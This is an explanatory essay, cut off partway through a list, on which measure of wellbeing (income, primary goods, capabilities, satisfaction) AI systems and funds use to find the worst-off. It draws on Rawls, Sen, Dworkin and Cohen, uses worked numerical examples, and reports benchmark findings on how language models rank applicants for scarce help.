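# Which measure of wellbeing AI systems should use when they give priority to the worst-off

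## Why helping the worst-off first requires a measure

A measure of wellbeing is what someone uses to rank people as better or worse off. It can be income, health, happiness, the freedom to live in a certain way, or several of these combined into one number. Charities, hospitals and welfare offices that want to help the worst-off first all need a measure, even if they never write it down. So do the AI systems that have begun to take over parts of their work. Public agencies have experimented with algorithms that assign support to jobseekers, and researchers have tested language models (the programs behind chatbots) on choosing which homeless household should get scarce housing. Different measures put different people at the bottom of the ranking, so the choice of measure strongly influences who gets help.

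The modern debate about that choice began with the economist Amartya Sen's lecture *Equality of What?* (1979). The philosopher G. A. Cohen restated the question in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), asking which aspects of a person's condition should count in themselves, and not just as a cause of something else, or as evidence or a proxy for it. A low income, for example, might be bad in itself, bad only because it leads to illness, or just a convenient sign of other problems.

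The main candidate measures of wellbeing are resources, primary goods, capabilities, subjective welfare and equivalent income. Resources include money. Primary goods are the philosopher John Rawls's list of all-purpose means, which includes rights and opportunities as well as income. Capabilities are what a person is really free to do and be. Subjective welfare covers states such as happiness or satisfaction with life. Equivalent income adjusts a person's income for ill health and other hardships according to that person's own priorities.

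### The measure and the rule

Lundgard (2020) explains in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* that any principle for distributing benefits has two parts. The measure specifies what to look at, and the rule specifies how to distribute it. "Equal incomes for everyone" combines income with a rule of equality. Changing the measure but not the rule could give "equal health for everyone", which would call for a very different government. Lundgard criticizes machine learning researchers for often combining the two under the name "fairness metric". One such metric requires a program's predictions to be right equally often for different groups of people, so its rule is equality and its measure is predictive accuracy. Someone who notices only the rule may never ask whether accuracy is what people should have equal amounts of.

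The rule "help the worst-off first" doesn't specify how to measure who is worst off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* makes a similar point about equality by comparing it with infant mortality. When a government resolves to reduce infant mortality, everyone knows what would count as success, even if nobody yet knows how to achieve it. But nobody can tell whether a government has succeeded in reducing inequality until somebody specifies what is unequal.

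Rawls judged a society by how its worst-off member fares, and as Sen pointed out, he measured this in primary goods, such as rights and income. Economists often credited him with the same rule applied to utility, meaning roughly happiness or satisfied desire. The choice of measure can change who counts as worst-off, because a person with few rights and little money may still be content.

### Three priority rules

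Maximin picks the option in which the worst-off person is best off. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off, and so on up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* illustrates both with three distributions of wellbeing among three people, (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6). Maximin ranks them equally because the lowest number in each is 1. Leximin ranks (1, 3, 6) first, because the second-lowest position rules out (1, 2, 5) and the top position then favours (1, 3, 6) over (1, 3, 5). Both rules would rank a fourth option, (2, 2, 2), above all three, even though its total is only 6, compared with 10 for (1, 3, 6).

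A prioritarian rule is less absolute. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit defines the underlying view: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Applying it means transforming each person's wellbeing so that gains at the bottom count for more, then adding up the results. A simple transformation is the square root. A rise in one person's wellbeing from 9 to 10 then adds 0.16 to the total, while a rise from 99 to 100 adds only 0.05.

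Parfit's main example comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability, and must choose between a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, and a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The first two columns below are Parfit's figures. Each of the other three shows a different way of adding them up, and the option with the higher number in that column is the better one by that method.

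| | Healthy child | Disabled child | Plain sum | Sum of square roots | Sum of −1/x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 | 7.63 | −0.1500 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 | 8.00 | −0.1511 |

The plain sum favours the suburb. Maximin favours the city, where the lowest level of wellbeing is 10 rather than 9. The two prioritarian columns give different results. Square roots give the disabled child too little priority to outweigh the healthy child's larger gain, while the steeper transformation in the last column narrowly favours the city. Parfit concedes that the priority view does not settle how much priority the worse-off should get, and that people must use their judgement.

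Prioritarianism is concerned with how badly off people are in absolute terms, not in comparison with others. Parfit's analogy is altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived in the valley. A prioritarian therefore sees no gain in making the better-off worse off for the sake of equality. The arithmetic also assumes that one unit is a roughly equal benefit whoever receives it, whereas maximin and leximin use only the order of the numbers.

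None of these rules specifies what its numbers measure. The formulas work the same way whether the numbers stand for money, health, happiness or freedom.

### Four people

Suppose a fund has one grant to give, and four people apply. Ben has an illness that limits his mobility. The fourth column of figures gives the yearly income each person would give up for perfect health, and the last column gives their income minus that amount.

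| | Income a year | Health (out of 100) | Life satisfaction (out of 10) | Would give up for perfect health | Income minus that sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9,000 | 90 | 7 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Ben | 24,000 | 35 | 7 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| Chloe | 40,000 | 85 | 2 | 4,000 | 36,000 |
| Dev | 16,000 | 60 | 5 | 10,000 | 6,000 |

The fund's instructions are to help the worst-off first. Ana is worst off by income, Ben by health, and Chloe, who has the most money of the four, by life satisfaction. Dev is worst off by the measure in the last column, a simple form of equivalent income. He earns 7,000 more than Ana, but he would give up well over half his income to have good health.

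So the same rule produces four different winners under four measures. Changing the rule would not help, because maximin, leximin and any prioritarian formula all give priority to people at the bottom of a ranking, and the ranking depends on the measure. The stronger the priority, the more the choice of measure matters. A fund that shared its money equally among the applicants would give Ana a quarter of it whatever it measured. A fund that follows maximin puts her first if it measures income and last if it measures health, where she has the best score.

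The fund also cannot simply look for an applicant who has less of everything, because no one in the table is behind another person on income, health and life satisfaction all at once. Dev is the closest to a compromise candidate, since he is second from the bottom on all three, but a fund that used any one of these measures would pass him over.

### Badly off, or able to gain the most

People often say "those who need help most" without deciding whether they mean the people who are worst off now (a level of wellbeing) or the people whom help would benefit most (a difference in wellbeing).

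Suppose a clinic has one free course of treatment, which would raise Ben's health score from 35 to 38 or Dev's from 60 to 80. Ben is in worse health, but Dev would gain far more. Clinics that all use health as their measure could still disagree about whom to treat. One that follows maximin would treat Ben. One that maximises total health would treat Dev, and so would one that maximises the sum of the square roots of the health scores, though a prioritarian formula that gave enough extra weight to the worse-off would favour Ben.

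Sen showed how sharply the two meanings can conflict. In his example, a disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as someone who is unusually easy to please. Someone who wants to maximize total utility will give the second person more money, because that person gains more utility from it. The disabled person is then worse off because of both the disability and the smaller income. Sen added that this need not always happen, since a disabled person may well gain more from extra money than others do, in which case the two meanings agree. Parfit notes that utilitarians, who want the greatest total benefit, also tend to favour the badly off because they are usually easier to help. The priority view differs in favouring them even when they are harder to help.

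The two meanings also require different data. One can, at least in principle, observe a person's level, but a system that ranks people by expected gain must forecast each person's life with and without the help.

Public services differ on whom to help first. American homeless services generally follow a "vulnerability first" policy, while medical triage often favours the patients who can improve most, according to *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025). The paper also describes a 2022 experiment in which 458 online participants chose which of two households should get intensive, longer-term housing support. Some tended to pick the household at higher risk of becoming homeless again, while others tended to pick the one at lower risk, which the researchers call an outcome-oriented choice. The same conflict can arise within a single job. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi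 and colleagues, 2026) observes that policy often requires staff to put the most vulnerable first, while managers assess those staff on results that reward choosing whoever will benefit most.

### Whose wellbeing, and over what time

A fund that has chosen income as its measure must still decide whether to count each person's income or their household's. Homeless services in the United States commonly rank households. If Ana lives with a partner who earns 60,000, a household measure takes her off the bottom of the list, even though the partner may share none of that money with her. If Dev is raising three children on his 16,000, the same measure may put him at the bottom.

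The other open question is how time matters in deciding who is worst off, and Parfit distinguishes three answers. Priority might go to people whose lives as a whole are worse, to people who are worse off now, or to people with the most urgent needs. Nagel and Rawls favour judging by whole lives. On that view, Ana may have little claim on the fund if her 9,000 is a trainee's wage in the last year before she qualifies as a dentist. If only the present counts, the fund will treat her the same as someone who has lived on 9,000 for thirty years.

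The most urgent need may not belong to the worst-off, and meeting it may not bring the largest benefit. Parfit imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that sometimes afflicts the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor. The treatment relieves so little pain that everyone involved would rather have the holiday, so someone who still chooses the treatment is giving the smaller benefit to people who are better off. Parfit does not find that choice absurd, but it gives priority to a kind of need rather than to the worst-off.

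The intake questionnaires in the St. Louis homeless services that Pokharel and colleagues studied record where a person sleeps and how long it has been since that person had stable housing. They therefore cover some of the person's past, but far less than a whole life.

### Three places where an AI system contains a measure

A system can contain a measure of wellbeing even if nobody calls it that. The measure can be implicit in the quantity that developers train the system to predict, in the objective it optimises, or in the judgement a language model makes when someone asks it who needs help most.

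Prediction is the most familiar case. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes an agency that wants to support clients who have some attribute it cannot yet observe. A program predicts the attribute from past records, and the agency uses the prediction to decide who gets support. In the paper's main example, the attribute is whether a jobseeker will be unemployed six months after registering. An agency that uses this predicted risk to find the worst-off has defined them as the people most likely to be out of work in six months. If Ana is young and healthy and has worked recently, the program could rate her as low risk and she could end up near the end of the queue, despite having the lowest income of anyone in it. More accurate predictions would not fix this, because they would still measure only the risk of unemployment.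 The paper's prioritarian version of the scheme instead ranks jobseekers by economic hardship or social exclusion.

An objective is the number that a system tries to maximise or minimise. It usually combines a measure with a rule, as in "maximise the lowest household income in the district". *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tests language models by having them assign tasks to members of a simulated community. It scores efficiency by return on investment and fairness by the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, towards 1, when one person has everything. Most of the 20 models tested favoured productivity, which led to severe inequality. That finding describes the trade-off the models made, but the benchmark's designers had already chosen what to count, because a Gini coefficient can only be calculated for a particular quantity,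 such as income.

The third place is harder to inspect. A developer can look up a prediction target or an objective in the code, but when an official asks a language model which applicant should come first, there may be no definition to look up, and the only evidence is the model's answers. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for help with medical costs, rent or education, and asked them to rate the requests by priority, rank them, or divide 10,000 dollars among them. The models favoured people whose need was attributed to outside causes over people who seemed to have brought it on themselves, and this effect was roughly ten times as large as the effects of race and gender.

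In one scenario, a tenant faces eviction. In one version the tenant lost a job after months of weak sales, and in another the employer fired the tenant for missing shifts because of drinking. The rest of the letter is the same, and the two tenants are equally badly off on any measure of income or housing. If a model ranks one above the other because of why they lost the job, the ranking is based on how deserving they are, although it is presented as priority for the worst-off.

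A model's answers also may not reflect any measure at all. Pokharel and colleagues asked models to compare people two at a time and then looked for circles, in which a model puts Ana ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Chloe, and Chloe ahead of Ana. No measure that gives each person a single score can produce that pattern, because if Ana's score ranks ahead of Ben's and Ben's ranks ahead of Chloe's, then Ana's must rank ahead of Chloe's.

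## Resources and primary goods

### Income and wealth

The simplest way for the fund to rank its four applicants is by money. People can exchange money for almost anything they want, and an official can check payslips and bank statements without asking anyone how they feel. But this ranking leaves out Ben's illness, the hours each person works, and free public services such as schools and clinics.

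Money also comes in two forms, yearly income and wealth, and comparing people on both requires a way to convert one into the other. Suppose Ana has an income of 9,000 a year and savings of 300,000, while Dev has an income of 16,000 and no savings. If the fund assumes that savings yield 4 percent a year, Ana has 21,000 a year and Dev is the poorer of the two. If it assumes 2 percent, Ana has 15,000 and is the poorer.

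Household size raises a similar problem. People who live together share rent, heating and a kitchen, so two people need less than twice the income of someone living alone to live equally well. Statisticians allow for this with an equivalence scale, which usually divides household income by less than the number of people in the household. One common scale divides by the square root of household size. The modified OECD scale divides by a total that counts the first adult as 1, every other person aged 14 or over as 0.5 and every younger child as 0.3. The table shows what Dev's 16,000 becomes if he is raising young children alone.

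| Dev's household | Divided by number of people | Divided by square root | Modified OECD scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child | 8,000 | 11,314 | 12,308 |
| Two children | 5,333 | 9,238 | 10,000 |
| Three children | 4,000 | 8,000 | 8,421 |

If Ana lives alone on 9,000, simple division puts Dev below her once he has one child, while the two equivalence scales do so only once he has three.

All these methods give every member of a household the same figure, which assumes they share equally. With a partner on 60,000, Ana would be counted as having about 48,800 on the square-root scale, more than Chloe, even if the partner shared nothing. Counting each person's own income avoids this mistake but treats Dev's children as having nothing. A fund that wanted to know what each person had would need to ask who pays for what inside the home, because payslips don't show that.

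### Dworkin's auction and insurance

Money is an external resource, but people also use their bodies and talents to get what they want. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin counted both as resources in *Equality of Resources* (1981), the second part of his essay *What Is Equality?* He imagined shipwreck survivors with no belongings who land on an uninhabited island with plenty of natural resources and want to divide it equally.

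Dworkin starts with the envy test, which a division of resources fails if anyone would afterwards prefer someone else's bundle to their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains that he thought this test too weak by itself, because some divisions pass it and still look unfair. For example, if someone traded everything on the island for fish and gave each survivor the same number, nobody would envy anyone else, but a survivor who hated fish could reasonably complain.

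So Dworkin adds an auction. Each survivor gets the same number of clamshells to use as money. An auctioneer divides the island into lots, proposes a price for each, and adjusts the prices until every lot has exactly one buyer. If many people want the beach, its price goes up, and whoever buys it has fewer shells left for farmland. The survivor who hates fish can buy something else. At the end, nobody should envy anyone else's bundle, because everyone could have bought that bundle with their own shells.

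After the auction, people's fortunes will diverge, and Dworkin considers some of this fair. A survivor who works long hours and ends up with more has not upset the equal division, because the envy test applies to a person's work and possessions together, over a whole life. Someone who envies the harvest but not the labour has no complaint. Differences due to luck are harder to judge, so Dworkin distinguishes option luck, the result of a deliberate gamble, from brute luck, the result of risks a person did not choose to run. He holds people responsible only for option luck. Insurance connects the two, because if everyone can insure their crops against storms at the same price, a farmer who declines has taken a gamble, and the loss of an uninsured crop is option luck.

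Nobody can insure against a disability they were born with. Dworkin therefore asks what insurance people would have bought if everyone had faced the same known chance of becoming disabled. The state collects the premiums as taxes and pays disabled people what the average person's policy would have paid. Suppose one person in fifty has an illness like Ben's and the average person would have bought cover worth 8,000 a year. Ignoring administrative costs, everyone pays 160 a year and Ben receives 8,000.

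This method is appealing because it specifies how much help Ben is owed. People who had to pay the premiums themselves would not buy unlimited cover, so the scheme limits what others owe him. The philosopher Andrew Williams defends it on these grounds in his half of Williams and Otsuka's *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*. He thinks prioritarians struggle to say how much help justice requires without either placing unreasonably heavy burdens on better-off people or relying heavily on intuition, and that hypothetical insurance may do better on both counts.

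But the payout may not solve the original problem. *Dworkin on equality*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, points out that a disabled person who receives a generous sum could still envy people who are able to work, both for their higher incomes and for the social and psychological benefits of a job. If Ben would still rather have Chloe's health and income than his own health, income and payout, the division fails Dworkin's original test. The scheme also pays what the average person would have insured for, which may be much less than Ben would have chosen.

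Dworkin deals with unequal talents in a similar way. *The Slavery of the Not So Talented* (Brown, 2010) explains why Dworkin does not include talents in the auction. Dworkin imagines a gifted farmer, Adrian, who would rather write poetry. Other survivors would bid a lot for the right to Adrian's labour, so Adrian would have to spend most of his clamshells to buy it back, or work as its new owners directed. Dworkin calls this the slavery of the talented. He instead imagines insurance against low earning power, with premiums that take a rising share of what people actually earn. The insurance pays out only if someone cannot earn the insured amount.

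Brown objects that these rules leave less talented people with little freedom. He imagines two people who both insure themselves at the thirtieth percentile of income, roughly what a decent standard of living requires. Jane could earn at the eightieth percentile. She can take a job she likes better or work part-time and still live decently, and her premiums fall with her income. John can only just reach the thirtieth percentile by working as hard as he can at his best-paid skill. If he works less, he drops below a decent income and the insurance pays him nothing, because he could have earned more.

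The economist John Roemer has a more basic objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proved that no scheme in Dworkin's framework can meet four modest conditions at once. The conditions are that a scheme should not leave everyone worse off than they could be under another scheme, should not make anyone worse off when total resources grow, should treat people with the same preferences and abilities alike, and should not harm the people it is supposed to help.

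Even without these faults, the scheme would provide only a test for a whole society's division of resources and a sum that each disadvantaged person should receive. It would not rank the fund's applicants. The fund could still use it to find which applicant falls furthest short of what the insurance would have paid, but it would have to guess what people would have bought in a market that never existed.

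### Expensive tastes

Dworkin would compensate people for disabilities and low earning power but not for expensive tastes. This distinction rests on a well-known argument against measuring how well off people are by how satisfied they are. Rawls gives a version of it in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", his chapter in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He imagines one person who is content with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes.

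1. If satisfaction is the measure, then of two people with equal incomes, the one who is harder to satisfy is worse off.
2. A fund that helps the worst-off first will therefore give that person more money.
3. Some people are hard to satisfy only because they have expensive tastes.
4. People help to form their own tastes, and can adjust them to the income they expect to have.
5. It is unfair to take money from people with modest tastes to spare others the results of their own lack of foresight or self-discipline.
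6. So satisfaction is the wrong measure for deciding who should get help.

Chloe has the highest income of the four applicants and the lowest life satisfaction. If she is miserable because she has trained herself to enjoy only wine she can't afford, the argument gives the fund a good reason to turn her down. But the argument doesn't apply if her misery comes from depression, because the fourth premise is then false of her.

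In his reply, Cohen agrees that nobody should have to pay for tastes that other people chose to develop, and that this defeats making everyone equally satisfied. But he denies that it supports measuring resources or primary goods instead, because people do not choose all their tastes. In his example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which is expensive. Paul has always hated fishing and can't help it. Their situation passes Dworkin's envy test, since Paul can afford to go fishing as easily as Fred can. Cohen thinks the egalitarian response is to subsidise Paul's photography. He would draw the line between what people are responsible for and what is bad luck, whereas Dworkin draws it between preferences and resources.

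Cohen also rejects satisfaction as the only measure. He describes a man who cannot move his legs and who can move his arms unusually well but suffers severe pain afterwards. An expensive medicine would prevent the pain. Cohen thinks egalitarians would give the man a wheelchair even if he were very cheerful by temperament, so they must care about more than his satisfaction. He thinks they would also pay for the medicine, although the man can already move his arms, so they must care about more than resources. Cohen proposes "equal access to advantage", where advantage includes both resources and welfare. He admits that he has no systematic account of what counts as an advantage or of how to compare two people's overall positions, so the fund could not yet use his proposal to produce a ranking.

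Cohen also sees a tension between how Rawls treats effort and how he treats tastes. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls declines to reward people for working hard, partly because nobody can separate their effort from the natural abilities and good fortune that make effort easier. Yet he leaves people to bear the full cost of their tastes, though he says only that they have "some part" in forming them. Cohen asks why people should bear that full cost if partial responsibility for their effort earns them no reward.

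The weak point of Cohen's view is that it depends on deciding what people have freely chosen, which may involve the whole problem of free will. Cohen accepts this and adds that choice comes in degrees. For instance, the more relevant information someone had when they chose, the weaker their complaint. Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, describes how Cohen later changed his mind and allowed compensation for an expensive taste, such as a love of opera, if the person chose it because they judged opera to be valuable. Knight argues against the change, partly because it may make compensation depend on morally arbitrary facts.

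A fund that followed Cohen would need to know how Chloe came to be so dissatisfied and whether she could have avoided it. A fund that measured only resources wouldn't need this information, which is a practical advantage. But that advantage doesn't rebut Cohen's claim that measuring resources alone is unfair to Paul.

### Rawls's primary goods

Rawls's own alternative to satisfaction is a list of five kinds of social primary goods:

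- basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and political rights
- freedom of movement and free choice of occupation
- the powers that come with offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that people normally need if they are to have a lively sense of their own worth

Rawls bases this list on what citizens need in order to act justly and to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life, not on a survey of what people want. Someone who can't question the religion they grew up with, for example, can't really revise their idea of a good life, so freedom of conscience goes on the list.

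One of Rawls's reasons for measuring these goods and not happiness is that they are open to public view. Anyone can check whether the law protects freedom of conscience, and although income and wealth are harder to measure, citizens can in principle settle who has more. Nobody has to examine anyone's state of mind. Cohen jokes about an official who calls from the Ministry of Equality to ask whether you are "unusually happy today". He thinks such intrusion is a good practical reason to avoid measuring welfare, but doesn't show that welfare is the wrong thing to care about.

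Primary goods also fit Rawls's view of responsibility. He holds that society must secure the liberties and opportunities and provide a fair share of the other primary goods, while citizens must adjust their aims to the share they can expect. A strong desire for something gives a person no extra claim to it, just as a strong religious belief gives no one a right to suppress other religions.

For Rawls, the deepest reason to use primary goods is that they are neutral between different ideas of a good life. He imagines a society of two groups that dislike each other's way of life. One values contemplation and the gentle care of nature, and the other enjoys risk, rivalry and adventure. An official would need a scale that both groups could accept to say which is living better, and Rawls thinks there is none. But both groups need liberties, opportunities and money, so people can compare their shares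 of these goods without agreeing on what to use them for.

Rawls uses this measure to define the least advantaged as the people with the lowest index of primary goods over a complete life. The index combines the different goods into one number. He treats these people as a group and uses a representative member to stand for their typical prospects. Because the group by definition contains only people who are born into it and stay there, the chance of rising out of it does not affect how he assesses their position.

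Rawls designed the measure for judging a society's main institutions, such as its constitution and economic system. He says that whether it suits other decisions is a separate question, and notes that doctors properly look at medical need. A fund that uses his measure to award a single grant is therefore applying it to a decision he did not claim it suited. He also assumes that everyone's physical and mental capacities fall within a normal range, and postpones the question of special medical needs. Ben may well fall outside that range. Rawls concedes that such cases may require a different or wider measure, and suggests that Sen's work on what people can do with their goods could supply it.

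### The index problem

A list of several goods produces a ranking only if someone specifies how much each good counts. Wolff (2013) explains in *The Indexing Problem Part One* that choosing between two sets of principles is easy when one would provide at least as much of every primary good as the other, and more of at least one. The choice becomes difficult when one set would provide more opportunity but less wealth, or more income but less power.

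In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), the economist Kenneth Arrow describes a haemophiliac who needs about 4,000 dollars' worth of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. He asks whether this person is as well off as a healthy person with the same income. If not, Rawls has to add health to his list of primary goods and say how much money it is worth. Arrow thought that comparing bundles of different goods was in principle as hard as comparing people's satisfaction, the problem primary goods were supposed to avoid.

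In the haemophiliac's case, the fund could avoid this problem by subtracting the 4,000 dollars from the person's income and comparing what is left. That works only when money can buy something close to normal health. If no treatment would restore Ben's mobility, the fund has no treatment cost to subtract and has to put a value on the mobility itself.

The four applicants show how much depends on that value. Dividing each person's income by 40,000, the highest in the group, and each health score by 100 puts the two goods on similar scales. The index is then a weighted average of the two results, with a weight between 0 and 1 on income and the rest on health. If income has a weight of 0.6, for instance, Dev's index is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

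| Weight on income | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.475 | 0.925 | 0.500 | Ben |
| 0.6 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.940 | 0.480 | Dev |
| 2/3 | 0.450 | 0.517 | 0.950 | 0.467 | Ana |

Ben is worst off if the weight on income is below about 0.56, Dev is worst off if it is between about 0.56 and 0.63, and Ana is worst off if it is higher. All three weights in the table sound reasonable, and nothing about the applicants shows which is right.

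Rawls classed health as a natural good, which institutions affect but do not directly distribute, and not as a social primary good. The table therefore illustrates the problem of weighting but is not an example of his index. The same problem could arise with two goods on his list, such as income and the powers of office.

Changing the scale can have the same effect as changing the weights. Suppose a fifth person applies, in good health and with an income of 80,000, and the fund now divides all incomes by 80,000. With the income weight still at 0.6, Ben's index falls to 0.32 and Dev's to 0.36, so Ben replaces Dev at the bottom even though nothing in either man's life has changed.

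The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, argues that Rawls's principle gets its content from the index and that Rawls never adequately explains how to construct it. Gibbard proposes a version that instead uses a partial ordering, which ranks some prospects against each other and leaves other pairs unranked. A simple partial ordering of the four applicants would rank one person above another only if the first had more of both income and health. This puts Chloe above Ben and Dev, whatever the weights. But it can't rank Ana, Ben and Dev against one another, so the fund still wouldn't know where to send its grant. Even a partial ordering can conflict with people's own preferences, a difficulty that matters for equivalent income.

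### Does the priority of liberty solve it?

Rawls thought the problem of weighing primary goods against each other was smaller than it looked, mainly because his principles come in lexical order. This means that each principle must be satisfied before the next one applies. Equal basic liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, and only then the distribution of income, wealth and the powers of office. In a just society everyone has the same liberties and the same fair opportunities, so nobody needs to weigh these against money. In the "simplest form" of his theory, Rawls also sets aside the powers of office and the bases of self-respect, which leaves only income and wealth to compare.

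This works if the society is already just in the first two respects, but many real societies are not. If the law denied Chloe the right to vote, a strict lexical ranking would put her below Ana, Ben and Dev even though she earns the most, no matter how small the restriction was or how poor the others were. Arrow points out that Rawls's principles describe an ideal and do not by themselves rank societies that fall short of it, so Rawls need not accept this result. But then Rawls offers no ranking for the circumstances in which a fund would use one.

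The case for the priority of liberty is also open to doubt. Arrow notes that Rawls's main argument for it rests on an empirical claim that nobody would give up liberty for more money, at least once they had reached a certain level of wealth. The people a fund is trying to help may be below that level. A family that is short of food might well accept some restriction on its freedom of movement in return for a secure income, and the fund would then still have to decide how much each good should count for that family.

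Lexical order is an extreme way of weighting goods, since any amount of the first good outweighs any amount of the second. Ben would be worst off if the fund put health before income, and Ana would be if it put income first. Dev would not be worst off under either order, although he is under some moderate weights. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine rankings into one, have found that the only indexes consistent with Rawls's argument are very simple ones in which some goods count vastly more than others.

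Reducing the list to income and wealth also leaves out differences that Rawls cared about. He grants that these two alone presumably can't settle whether a property-owning democracy is better than democratic socialism, since that depends partly on who holds power at work. Income and wealth are also still two separate goods, and as in the example of Ana's savings, which of two people counts as poorer can depend on the assumed rate of return.

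Rawls further replied that only the least advantaged need exact weights, since better-off groups usually have more of every good that is unequally distributed. He would find the weights by asking which combination of goods it would be rational for a representative member of the worst-off group to prefer. Fleurbaey (2006) quotes and examines this reply in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*.

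The first part of this reply correctly rules out Chloe, who has more of both of the fund's goods than Ben or Dev. The problem with the second part is that the fund would have to choose a representative of the least advantaged before it could find out who they are. Dev would give up 10,000 a year for perfect health, a gain of 40 points, or 250 a point. In the index above, that corresponds to an income weight of about 0.62, and Dev comes out worst off. Ana would pay only 100 a point and Ben about 92. Those values correspond to income weights of about 0.8, and with either of them Ana comes out worst off.

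The philosopher Richard Arneson presents this difficulty as a dilemma. If the index uses the same weights for everyone, people with unusual priorities can complain that the fund is judging their lives by someone else's idea of what matters. This is a form of perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are better than others whatever people themselves think, and Rawls wanted to avoid it. If the weights instead follow each person's own preferences, the index seems to become a measure of satisfaction, which he also wanted to avoid.

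Rawls replied to economists that choosing the weights in an index of primary goods is a moral and practical problem about how to share resources fairly, not an attempt to measure a hidden psychological quantity. Fleurbaey finds this illuminating but not enough to meet Arrow's challenge. However, he agrees with Roemer that Arneson's dilemma leaves out a kind of index that ranks each person's possible situations in the order that person would put them, without using any information about how satisfied they are. Such an index, for example equivalent income, gives the same score to two people with the same income, health and priorities, even if one of them is much more cheerful.

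## Capabilities: what people are able to do and be

Money and the other goods on Rawls's list are useful because of what people can do with them, and some people can do much more than others with the same amount. Sen argued in his 1979 lecture that goods are therefore the wrong thing to measure, and proposed measuring capabilities instead.

### Sen's argument

Sen's argument begins with differences between people in health, climate, location, working conditions, temperament and body size (a larger person needs more food and clothing). He grants that an index of primary goods might be quite a good measure if people were very alike, so his argument depends on these differences being large and common. Rawls had warned that "hard cases" such as severe disability can distract our moral judgement by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replied that leaving these cases out for fear of making a mistake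 may guarantee the opposite mistake, and that differences in need are widespread anyway.

Sen thinks goods matter because of what they do for people, and he accuses Rawls of a kind of "fetishism" for treating the goods themselves as the advantage. If Sen is right, one person can be worse off than another who has equal goods, and a fund that compares their goods will wrongly rank them as equal.

Happiness is also something that goods do for people, but Sen describes a man who may have a claim to help that the fund would miss if it measured happiness. Much like the cheerful man in Cohen's wheelchair example, he is disabled but has the same goods as everyone else and is just as contented. Extra money would raise his happiness by less than it would raise other people's. He therefore has no claim based on a lack of primary goods, on low utility or on how much utility he would gain. Anyone who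 still thinks he has a claim must base it on something else, and Sen suggests his inability to move about. Sen's other examples of "basic capabilities" include being able to meet one's nutritional needs and to take part in the life of the community.

This last step will persuade only people who share the intuition that the contented man has a claim. Defenders of resources can also reply more simply that we should keep measuring money and give disabled people more of it. They then have to decide who gets the extra money and how much. Dworkin's insurance scheme is one way to do that, but the fund could more easily find out whether Ben can get to the shops. Lundgard adds that money may not remove the obstacle, for example if an employer refuses to adapt a workplace.

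### Functionings and the capability set

A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being nourished or travelling to work. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. Ratti and Graves (2025) illustrate the difference with a standard example in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*. People who are fasting and people who are starving both go without food, but only those who are fasting could eat if they chose to.

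Sen also gave the idea a mathematical form. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use a version of it in which

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x stands for the goods a person has, c for personal characteristics such as strong legs or the ability to read, and s for features of the society, such as buses and customs. The function f is a way of using the goods, and b is the resulting list of functionings. A person can choose among the available goods and ways of using them but, in the short run, can't change c or s. Q is the set of every b the person could reach, and it represents their freedom.

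The characteristics and conditions in c and s are called conversion factors because they determine how much a person can do with a given resource. Ratti and Graves list personal, social and environmental conversion factors. For example, a bicycle greatly expands what someone can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths and a mild climate, but not in a desert.

Suppose Ben wants to live in a decent flat and be able to get around town. He needs a flat without stairs, which costs more, and he can't use the buses, so he has to pay for adapted taxis. The table compares him with a healthy person on the same income of 24,000 a year, ignoring their other bills.

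| | Flat | Getting about | Both | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 14,000 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 9,000 |
| Ben now | 17,000 | 8,000 | 25,000 | −1,000 |
| Ben, if the buses had ramps | 17,000 | 1,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 |

Ben can afford the flat or the taxis but not both. An official who checked each functioning separately would find that he is able to live in a decent flat and able to get about, and would miss the problem. This is why Q contains whole combinations of functionings.

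The model also shows more than one way to help. Another 1,000 a year would change x, and would just cover both costs. Ramps would change s, and a treatment that restored his mobility would change c. London and Heidari say that choosing among these is always an ethical question. The fund can offer only a grant, but the ramps would also help everyone else in town who can't climb onto a bus.

### Which capabilities count

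People can do countless things, and most of them have no bearing on who is worst off. Sen declined to draw up a fixed list of the ones that matter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, he holds that no list is complete because any list should be open to revision. He would have the people affected choose through public discussion.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), replies that the approach can't support a theory of justice until somebody specifies which capabilities are most important to protect. Some freedoms are trivial, and others are bad. Ratti and Graves give the example of the capability to become a hitman. Nussbaum's own list has ten entries:

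- life
- bodily health
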